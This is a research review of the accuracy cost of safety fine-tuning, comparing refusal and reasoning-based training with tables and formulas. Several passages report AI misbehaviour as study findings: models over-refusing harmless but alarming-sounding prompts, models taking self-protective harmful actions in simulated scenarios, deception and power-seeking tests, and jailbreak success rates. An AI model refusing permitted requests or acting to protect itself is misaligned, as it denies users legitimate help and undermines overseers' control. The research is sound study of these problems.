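Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The formula predicts 44.2% accuracy for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts completely, and 28.6% if the facts were all unknown. Training on unknown facts alone did the most damage, with accuracy on highly known test facts falling from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Removing the unknown facts from the training data, or stopping early, avoided most of the harm.

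Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment to separate learning the task from learning facts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts, which could teach it only the question-and-answer format, and 8,000 unknown ones. They then tested it on highly known facts held out of training. In the first pass or two, the model learned the format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As the model learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. When they trained without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with falls of 11 to 12 points.

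Learning new facts might have weakened the model's knowledge of old ones by filling its limited capacity, or by training it to answer whether or not it knew. Researchers tested these explanations by inventing places and assigning each to a country. Some had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were random identifiers. Limited capacity or a habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy about equally in both conditions.

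They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with identifier tokens. With 10,000 invented places of each kind, the damage followed how closely the model's internal representation of the names resembled that of real cities before any fine-tuning:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Fall in held-out accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
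| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has an internal vector $k$ (its key) and each answer has a vector $u$. After one step on a new fact with key $k_j$ and answer $a_j$, the score of a possible answer $y$ to an old question with key $k_h$ changes by

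$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j \rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

where $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. This has the same form as the interference term above, with the inner product split into one factor for the answers and one for the subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan too, because the two keys overlap. For a random identifier the first factor is just as large, but the second is small. Facts that the model held only narrowly, with a rival answer close behind, are the easiest to lose.

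Their remedy is self-distillation. They trained the model on the known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and added a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a penalty on this divergence, held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalties on the size of the weight changes were much less effective. Developers who don't want the model to learn new facts can instead train only the attention layers. When this was tested, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on held-out facts.

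Training on ordinary instruction data caused a smaller loss. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the same small model had 79.5% accuracy on held-out facts, 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run. With self-distillation, its final accuracy was 85.2%. Much of the 15-point loss in the main experiment therefore comes from using a training set that is half unknown facts, which few developers would do.

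### What carries over to safety data

Most safety data contains few new facts, and a stock refusal contains none. The closest match to such data in these experiments is the training set of only known facts, which barely affected the facts the model knew well. This mechanism predicts little damage from refusals, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that refusal wording had no consistent effect on general test scores. But it can't easily explain why MMLU accuracy fell by four points in PsychoSafe, where the model trained on only 14 different answers.

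The prediction is less reassuring for facts the model knows poorly. Kaplan and colleagues tested "weakly known" facts, for which the right answer was never the model's top answer in the 20 prompts used to sort them. Without this training, the model got about 15 to 17% of these right in the later evaluation. After training on highly known facts alone, it got 4 to 5% right, compared with 14% when the training set also included unknown facts. Accuracy on partly known facts fell from about 64% to 60%. The researchers suggest that training on highly known facts may reinforce a way of retrieving answers that works only for those facts.

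In their dataset, 5.3% of the questions were about weakly known facts and 32.4% were about partly known ones, so the two falls lowered overall accuracy by about two points, partly offset by a small gain on well-known facts. A specialised field probably has a larger share of weakly known facts, so overall accuracy would fall further there. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues' model answered 60.1% of partly known questions correctly after training on highly known facts, compared with 69.9% after training on partly known ones.

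Safety data that goes beyond refusals may also contain facts new to a small model, such as the name of a local crisis service or a legal deadline, especially if a larger model wrote the answers. If the overlap explanation is right, learning these facts would do the most harm to the model's knowledge of related ones. For example, training on answers about overdoses would put knowledge of ordinary doses at more risk than knowledge of capital cities. None of the experiments above tested this, and a general benchmark like MMLU could easily miss such damage.

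### When the knowledge remains but the model doesn't use it

A model that answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the fact stored. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. That seems too few steps to erase facts that took 80,000 steps to learn.

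To check whether the knowledge was lost, the researchers briefly retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the original people. It then answered questions about the other half almost perfectly. Even at the end of the second task, this procedure recovered 96% accuracy. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts but lost the connection between them and the questions.

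In the first 150 steps, the gradients for the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions. A negative inner product correctly predicts that performance will fall, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts. The gradient describes how the loss changes, and the loss rises whether or not the facts are lost.

Models also fail to use much of their knowledge even without such damage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it in the original article, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two asked in the reverse direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26 to 34% of them.

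Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but directly recalled only 63.3% of those it had stored. Smaller models stored fewer facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. When a model that small gives a wrong answer after safety training, it may never have stored the fact.

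### Training on another model's answers

The answers used in safety fine-tuning often come from a larger model. In experiments published in 2026, researchers used LoRA to train models, called students, on a different model's answers to Alpaca prompts, which are ordinary chat data rather than safety data. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests. Most students kept their scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. Some did much worse on two sets of harder mathematics problems, MATH-500 and olympiad questions. The damage grew with problem difficulty and varied greatly between pairs of models. With 200 problems per test, a difference of a few points could be chance, so only the larger drops are informative.

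The researchers concluded that training had pushed the students into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which they used badly. Copying a weaker model does not explain the decline, because Qwen students also got worse when they trained on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. Removing the mathematics problems from the training data made no difference. A poor reasoning style would hurt hard mathematics, which needs a long chain of steps, far more than MMLU, which needs only a one-token answer.

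An experiment tested whether the damage was general. The researchers trained a student on an equal mix of answers in its own style and answers from the other model, with a different system prompt label for each. At test time, the student did worse at mathematics only under the other model's label. If training had destroyed the ability itself, the student should have done poorly under both labels.

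An unusual style was not enough to cause the problem. When student models trained on pirate-speak answers they had generated themselves, their scores fell little or not at all on most of the tests. Some Qwen models can answer with or without first writing a reasoning passage. When the researchers trained these models without the passage and tested them with it, their scores also fell less, presumably because the training had not changed their reasoning style.

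These results came mainly from LoRA training. The researchers considered whether LoRA's restricted updates might cause only shallow damage, while full fine-tuning could erase abilities permanently. But when they trained all the weights, the Qwen students behaved as they had with LoRA. Llama 70B was an exception, and its mathematics got worse under both labels. The researchers suggest that it may not have distinguished its own style well from that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama that supplied the training answers. Lasting damage is another possible explanation.

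*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) offers a more general predictor of forgetting, which is how far a model's predictions on the new task move from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. RL tends to move them less than SFT for the same improvement, so it causes less forgetting. One result from the student experiments seems to contradict this. Training on lists of numbers written by another model did little damage, even though the lists were harder for the student to predict than ordinary answers.

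The two findings are compatible because the student's average loss on another model's text is the sum of two things, the text's own randomness and the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If both models chose evenly among the 900 three-digit numbers, the student's loss would be high, about 6.8 nats per number, but the divergence would be zero and the student would have nothing to learn.

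*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports a similar loss with alignment data. It examines Qwen3-32B after training on about 10,000 answers, with reasoning, written by Claude Opus. The answers expressed a philosophy of impermanence meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself. The training cut the rate of harmful self-interested actions in simulated scenarios from over 40% to between 2 and 10%. But accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 70% to between 46 and 51%.

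De la Fuente and Conmy prevented most of this loss by mixing in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated general prompts, about 23% of the training data. GPQA accuracy was then 68.7%, and harmful actions stayed at 4%. Answers to the same prompts from another Claude model, Sonnet, did not restore the score, so the benefit came from using Qwen's own answers and not from the extra variety. This experiment is probably the closest of these to safety fine-tuning, though its data contained a philosophical outlook instead of refusals. They note that they didn't test the model's abilities on prompts like those in the alignment data, where damage might remain.

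Part of the lost accuracy came from questions the model didn't answer. In one run, the trained model gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original, and its overall accuracy was 50.5%. It was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did finish, when both were scored on the same ones. It was therefore right on about 71% of the questions it answered, the same as the original model, only because the questions it failed to finish were also harder for the original. A longer limit on answers didn't help.

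### Tests that separate lost from unexpressed knowledge

Four kinds of test can help to tell whether a model has lost knowledge. Each tries again to elicit the knowledge, so success is more informative than failure. A model may fail because the fact is missing or because the test didn't elicit it.

To test whether the knowledge is lost, a tester can briefly fine-tune the damaged model on data that doesn't contain the answers. If the score recovers, the model must have kept the knowledge. In the student experiments, fine-tuning on a small number of the student's own earlier answers to general chat prompts usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Llama 70B recovered only partly after full fine-tuning. RL on olympiad problems worked for some students but not others, so a failed recovery may be due to the method rather than lost knowledge.

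Recovering the knowledge can also undo the training that caused the loss. When de la Fuente and Conmy added Qwen's own answers after the alignment training instead of during it, GPQA accuracy rose to 71.2%, but harmful actions returned to 41%, about the original rate. Anyone using this test on a safety-tuned model should therefore measure its refusals again. If they have disappeared, the test has shown that the knowledge survived, but not that the model can keep both the knowledge and the refusals.

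**Repeated sampling.** If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $N$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^N$. With 64 attempts, a fall in $p$ from 30% to 5% reduces this chance only from nearly 100% to about 96%. A model that has lost the ability completely still has no chance. In the student experiments, the gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original on olympiad problems narrowed as the number of attempts rose to 64, but it didn't close. Most of the ability was therefore still there, though some may have been lost.

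The test is unsuitable for questions with only a few possible answers, because a model guessing among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts. The test can also miss knowledge the model has. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model scored perfectly on a measure of its internal knowledge of an answer but was very unlikely to produce that answer even once in repeated sampling.

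**Prefilled openings.** The tester writes the start of the answer in the original model's style and lets the damaged model continue. If the new style is the problem, a short opening should help a lot. The opening might also contain part of the solution, so the test needs a comparison. In the student experiments, the researchers gave the same Qwen-written openings to a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers and to Llama models. The Qwen model improved much faster as the openings got longer, which suggests that they restored its own way of reasoning and did more than supply steps of the solution.

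To check whether a safety-tuned model can still give a correct dose, a tester could replace its usual disclaimer with the first few words of the original model's answer and let it continue. Calderon and colleagues' test for stored facts similarly gives the model the original passage up to the missing fact. A long passage helps the model more than a user's question would, so a correct completion shows that the fact is stored, but not that a user could get it.

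A model may recognise an answer that it can't produce. Calderon and colleagues asked models about the same facts in free-answer and multiple-choice questions. When the models had to write the answer, most did worse on reversed questions, such as which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. GPT-5, for example, recalled 74% of the reversed facts and 82.9% of the others. When the models chose from four options, the reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models had learned the link between, for example, the band and the club, but couldn't always use it to write an answer.

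If multiple-choice accuracy holds steady while free answers to the same questions get worse, the model has probably kept the knowledge but stopped expressing it. A stable MMLU score alone can't establish this, because MMLU is multiple-choice and doesn't test the answers the model would write for a user. If both scores fall, the knowledge may be damaged, but the model may also have got worse at following the multiple-choice format. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a fall from 45% to 35% removes half of the accuracy above chance.

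Letting the model reason before it answers is a useful addition to any of these tests. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, models designed for reasoning used it to recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. A safety-tuned model that gives the wrong dose immediately but the right one after reasoning has kept the fact, though a person who gets the immediate answer still gets the wrong dose.

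## How much accuracy safety fine-tuning costs

Published measurements of the safety tax range from about half of a model's reasoning accuracy to nothing at all. In their survey, Wang and colleagues define the tax as something that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* has a more neutral definition, which compares performance $J$ before safety training (weights $\theta_0$) and after it (weights $\theta$):

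$$\text{tax} = \max\left(J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\; 0\right)$$

This definition counts every gain as zero, so random errors don't cancel out. Suppose the same model takes AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, twice with randomly sampled answers, and solves about 40% of the problems on average. Over many such pairs of tests, the measured tax could average as much as 5 percentage points. Several of the results below depend heavily on AIME.

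### The largest reported loss

The term became common after Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested how safety fine-tuning affects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary chat model. They trained all its weights with SFT for five passes over 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

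They compared two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is several paragraphs long and discusses the particular request. The table gives accuracy on three tests and the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
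|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but halved the model's accuracy, making it worse on all three tests than the chat model it came from. This loss is too large to be due to chance. On GPQA alone, the model answered 46 fewer of the 198 questions correctly.

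The average loss of 7.09 points from SafeChain is less certain, because almost half of it comes from AIME, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve. The model also got 14 fewer questions right on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH-500. Since all three scores fell, some of the loss is probably real.

Safety fine-tuning can make a model's answer less accurate without making it even look safe. In one example, Huang and colleagues asked for the Spanish counterpart of an English swear word. The original s1.1 found it after long reasoning. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer, but it wrongly said that Spanish had no direct equivalent beginning with the same letter, and listed other swear words instead. The automatic judge flagged both answers as offensive.

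Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more reasoning models made from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy from 49.49% to 34.85% and DeepSeek-32B's from 55.56% to 40.40%. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy to 41.41% without making it safer, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-32B's accuracy fell only to 54.55%, which is two fewer correct answers.

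DeepSeek-32B had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the SafeChain answers came from a 70-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. Huang and colleagues therefore suggested that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this idea, reporting that reasoning declined more when the safety data was further from the model's own distribution. But SafeChain reduced DeepSeek-32B's harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so it may have done less damage simply because it changed the model less.

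### Refusing and not reasoning

DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse and to answer almost without thinking, and either change could have lowered its accuracy. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, separated the two effects by training four reasoning models on different kinds of refusal. Each training set had 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and 100 harmless prompts that sounded alarming.

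In one version, the reasoning was empty and every answer was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." In another, GPT-4o wrote a short passage of reasoning before each answer. In a third, it checked each request against the same eight categories of harm. The third version is about as formulaic as DirectRefusal, but the model still has to assess the request.

Fine-tuning DeepSeek-32B on empty reasoning lowered its average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME and the coding test LiveCodeBench from 73.5% to 54.4%. Accuracy was 75.3% with short reasoning and 74.8% with the checklist. All three versions answered harmful prompts with refusals, so learning to refuse doesn't explain the loss. Short or repetitive reasoning doesn't explain it either, so the cause seems to be reasoning that contributes nothing to the answer.

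The versions with reasoning also made the model safer. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests on it, both directly and with two methods for getting around its refusals. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 52.0% to 1.3% with short reasoning and 2.7% with the checklist, but only to 26.7% with empty reasoning.

Empty reasoning affected the four models very differently. It didn't change the 7-billion-parameter model's average score, and it lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's by about 3 points. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points in coding but less than 2 on either mathematics test. DeepSeek-32B lost 40 points on MATH-500 and 19 on AIME, while its coding score rose slightly.

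The models seem to have learned to skip their reasoning on some kinds of prompt, since general damage to reasoning would probably have lowered scores in both subjects. This would also explain why DeepSeek-32B lost more on MATH-500 than on the much harder AIME, if it skipped its reasoning more often when a problem looked easy. If the models are skipping their reasoning, much of their ability should remain, and a prefilled opening might recover it.

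A second set of results from DeepSeek-32B supports the same conclusion. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer about 41,000 harmful prompts using a written safety policy. GPT-4o scored the answers on safety, relevance to the policy and quality of reasoning, and the researchers kept 1,000 of those with full marks on all three. They then trained all of DeepSeek-32B's weights on these answers for five passes, as Huang and colleagues had done. The table shows results from the three studies of DeepSeek-32B.

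| Training answers | Reasoning before the refusal | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | One fixed sentence | GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 |
| SafeChain (1,000 examples) | Long | GPQA | 55.56 | 54.55 |
| STAR-1 | Long, based on a policy | GPQA | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Stock refusal | None | Mathematics and coding | 73.5 | 54.4 |
| Written by GPT-4o | Fixed checklist | Mathematics and coding | 73.5 | 74.8 |
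| Written by GPT-4o | Short | Mathematics and coding | 73.5 | 75.3 |

The gain from STAR-1 is ten questions, which could be chance, but the falls of 15 and 19 points are too large to be chance. The GPT-4o results also count against the idea that the data must resemble the model's own writing. GPT-4o doesn't belong to the DeepSeek family and had no special training in reasoning, yet its answers did no measurable harm. Resemblance may still matter for long reasoning, where the model has more of another model's style to copy.

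### The disagreement over SafeChain

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's 7- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning models kept their performance on six mathematics and coding tests after training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, which include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Huang and colleagues, who used 1,000 of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, said that their own results contradicted this.

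Some of the scores that Jiang and colleagues report are too unstable to show how safety training affects accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% after safety training, a gain of eight problems. But Wang, Tu and colleagues measured the same model at 33.3% without safety training, and Zhang and colleagues at 39.2%, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from an unusually low first score. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, also rose, from 39.0% to 63.4%, but Wang, Tu and colleagues measured it at 73.8% without safety training.

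Before safety fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.8%, 81.0% and 86.6% on MATH-500 in the three studies. Differences in testing conditions alone therefore changed the score by up to 23 points, over three times the average loss that Huang and colleagues found with SafeChain. Only comparisons within one study, under the same conditions, give a reliable estimate of how much safety fine-tuning reduces accuracy.

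Jiang and colleagues paired SafeChain's 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these answers lowered LiveCodeBench accuracy from 39.3% to 14.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 40.4% to 17.4% in the larger model, whereas SafeChain left both scores almost unchanged. The larger model also lost 16.6 points on MATH-500 with the GPT-3.5 answers, compared with 3.4 with SafeChain. The prompts were identical, so the difference must come from the answers.

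But the GPT-3.5 answers made the models much safer. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, compared with 53.4% after SafeChain. SafeChain may reduce accuracy so little partly because it improves safety less. STAR-1 is better evidence that the trade-off between safety and accuracy is avoidable, because it raised the same model's rate to 99.0% on a slightly different version of the test.

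Wang, Tu and colleagues also retested SafeChain. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five tests went from 60.4% to 60.6% with 1,000 examples and 59.7% with 40,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 44.2% to 41.3% with 1,000 examples and 40.0% with 40,000. Most of this decline came from AIME, but the model also lost 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain that loss.

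These results conflict less than they seem to. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek models' accuracy by between 0 and about 4 points. The losses of 7 or 8 points occurred in s1.1 and LIMO, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test. The type of model explains the pattern better than the amount of data does, as Huang and colleagues' suggestion about resemblance would predict.

### Small average losses and what they leave out

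Safety fine-tuning with STAR-1 raised the average rate of safe answers by 40 percentage points across five DeepSeek reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Accuracy fell most in the 7-billion-parameter model, by 3.0 points, and rose by 1.3 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Changes on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than the mathematics tests do, ranged from −1.3 to +1.2 points.

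Models can lose little accuracy on these tests and still become less useful. Two models trained on STAR-1 appropriately answered only 68.9% of the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Mathematics tests would not have revealed this problem, because their questions don't sound dangerous. Adding up to 915 harmless examples to the training data raised the share of appropriate answers to 78.1%. Reasoning scores also rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%, but safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

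Averages can also hide the loss of particular facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They counted the questions that each model got right before a training stage and wrong after it. Since some of the earlier right answers were lucky guesses, they subtracted the number of such changes expected by chance. With $k$ options per question, $F$ as the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, their measure is

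$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, but 60 answers change from right to wrong and 60 others from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but $F$ is 6%. The chance term is about 1.3%, so the model has forgotten about 4.7% of the answers.

Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models and 12 benchmarks. They call forgetting low if it is under 10%, moderate from 10 to 20%, and high above that. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, caused low to moderate forgetting. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, the kind of knowledge that advice often depends on. Instruction tuning also produced large gains in mathematics, so an overall average would have partly hidden the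 losses. Forgetting was generally lower in larger models.

These figures cover instruction tuning as a whole, so they can't show how much of the forgetting came from safety data. The measure also counts a fact as forgotten when the model still knows it but stops expressing it. For instance, some models trained heavily on code began to answer multiple-choice questions with a number from one of the options instead of that option's letter.

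The trend with size also doesn't hold for every kind of safety data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on empty reasoning left the 7-billion-parameter model's average score intact but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's by 19 points. A larger model may retain facts better and still learn a bad way of answering.

Teaching good behaviour before fine-tuning begins might also avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. The base model trained with these documents chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the one trained without them. All the models later went through the same SFT and DPO.

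Tice and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. But on MMLU, both of the late versions fell from 53% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with their comment that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be normal variation between runs. The scenarios tested deception and the pursuit of power, not refusals, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety fine-tuning.

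### How training settings change the loss

The number of safety examples seems to matter less than what they contain. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples that included reasoning, and accuracy stayed stable. Fine-tuning on a small dataset also isn't damaging in itself. Harmon and colleagues found minimal forgetting in the s1.1 and LIMO models after the brief reasoning training that created them, but fine-tuning s1.1-32B on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples later halved its accuracy.

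Huang and colleagues' high learning rate may have increased the accuracy losses they measured. They used $5 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times the rate that worked best for Zhang and colleagues, who found that higher rates made a model worse at reasoning and easier to attack. Wang, Tu and colleagues used $1 \times 10^{-5}$. The learning rate can't explain why DirectRefusal reduced accuracy so much more than SafeChain, since Huang and colleagues trained on both in the same way.

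Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of data size and learning rate only on the 7-billion-parameter model, which was also the one that lost no accuracy from empty reasoning. The amount of data might have had a larger effect on a more sensitive model.

The order of training could matter too. Huang and colleagues started from models that had finished their reasoning training and then trained them only for safety, a sequence they describe as a simplified version of how DeepSeek made R1. But DeepSeek's own account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a final stage of RL that continued to reward correct reasoning while it introduced safety:

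$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The general reward came from one model that scored helpfulness and another that scored safety. DeepSeek used these two only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the scores. The company also published results from before and after this stage:

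| Test | Before the final stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Reasoning held up or improved, as one would expect if training continued to exercise it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training, because this model is much larger than the others here and no version of it went through the same stage without the safety reward. Still, it shows that a developer can add safety training to a strong reasoning model without a loss like the one from DirectRefusal.

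The results for short factual questions are less clear, as accuracy rose in English and fell in Chinese. A model gets no credit for declining to answer, so the Chinese result could reflect more refusals, weaker recall or something unrelated to safety. Most studies of how much accuracy reasoning models lose in safety fine-tuning would miss a change like this, because they test mathematics, code and multiple-choice science. Those tests are well suited to detecting when a model has stopped reasoning, but they provide little evidence of whether it can still state a dose or a legal deadline from memory.

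## Small models and specialised fields

There is no strong evidence so far that safety fine-tuning does the most damage in small models and specialised fields, though there are reasons to expect it. A small model has fewer weights to hold both refusals and facts, and a field such as medicine depends on many facts that a model knows only weakly. Published comparisons, however, show no consistent increase in damage as models get smaller. In one study, medical safety training greatly reduced performance on medical exam questions, but the researchers tested only one model, of 7 billion parameters.

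### Losses by model size

In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, small enough for phones and similar devices. They compared ordinary refusal training with two methods that teach a model to reason about safety before answering. With deliberative alignment, the model reasons about every request. With EASE, their own method, it reasons only about jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and answers everything else directly.

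| Model | Training | MMLU | HellaSwag | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None added | 58.08 | 60.28 | 42.79% |
| | Refusal | 57.50 | 58.29 | 23.26% |
| | Deliberative | 57.44 | 59.32 | 11.70% |
| | EASE | 57.71 | 59.40 | 6.90% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None added | 64.60 | 70.20 | 46.70% |
| | Refusal | 61.91 | 68.30 | 18.50% |
| | Deliberative | 63.51 | 69.60 | 11.20% |
| | EASE | 63.95 | 70.40 | 5.35% |
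| Llama-3.2-3B | None added | 58.37 | 66.70 | 32.50% |
| | Refusal | 56.86 | 63.21 | 12.73% |
| | Deliberative | 57.02 | 65.85 | 11.10% |
| | EASE | 57.24 | 66.17 | 3.35% |

Refusal training lowered accuracy modestly, by 0.6 to 2.7 points on MMLU and by 1.9 to 3.5 points on HellaSwag. The smallest model lost the least on MMLU, and its 0.6-point drop is close to the margin of error, which is about 0.4 points for a single score on a test of roughly 14,000 questions.

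Both reasoning methods, deliberative alignment and EASE, made the models safer than refusal training did and usually reduced accuracy less. Part of EASE's advantage may come from its data, which included 1,750 answers to ordinary requests, whereas the refusal training appears to have used only harmful prompts. Deliberative alignment is less practical on a small device because it lengthened the average HellaSwag response by 298 tokens, while EASE left the length almost unchanged.

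Shi and colleagues argue that refusal training is a particular problem for small models because of their limited capacity, but they didn't train a larger model for comparison. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared four chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using SFT to train them on safe answers that a stronger model had written to fit a safety policy.

| Model | MMLU-Pro before | After | Share lost, above guessing | MATH-500 before | After | Share lost |
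|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.07 | 28.22 | 14% | 19.4 | 13.8 | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.29 | 65.88 | 1% | 72.8 | 70.8 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.70 | 45.95 | 14% | 53.4 | 40.4 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.28 | 53.24 | 12% | 58.2 | 50.6 | 13% |

The 3-billion-parameter model lost fewer percentage points of accuracy than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on both tests. This comparison makes small models look more robust than they are, because a model that starts with a low score has less to lose. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. The loss was nearly the same in these three models when measured as a share of the accuracy above that level.

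The mathematics results fit the expectation better, with the share lost falling from 29% to 24% to 13% as size increased. But Qwen3-4B, the second smallest of the four models, lost almost nothing on either test. Its newer design or training seems to have mattered more than its size.

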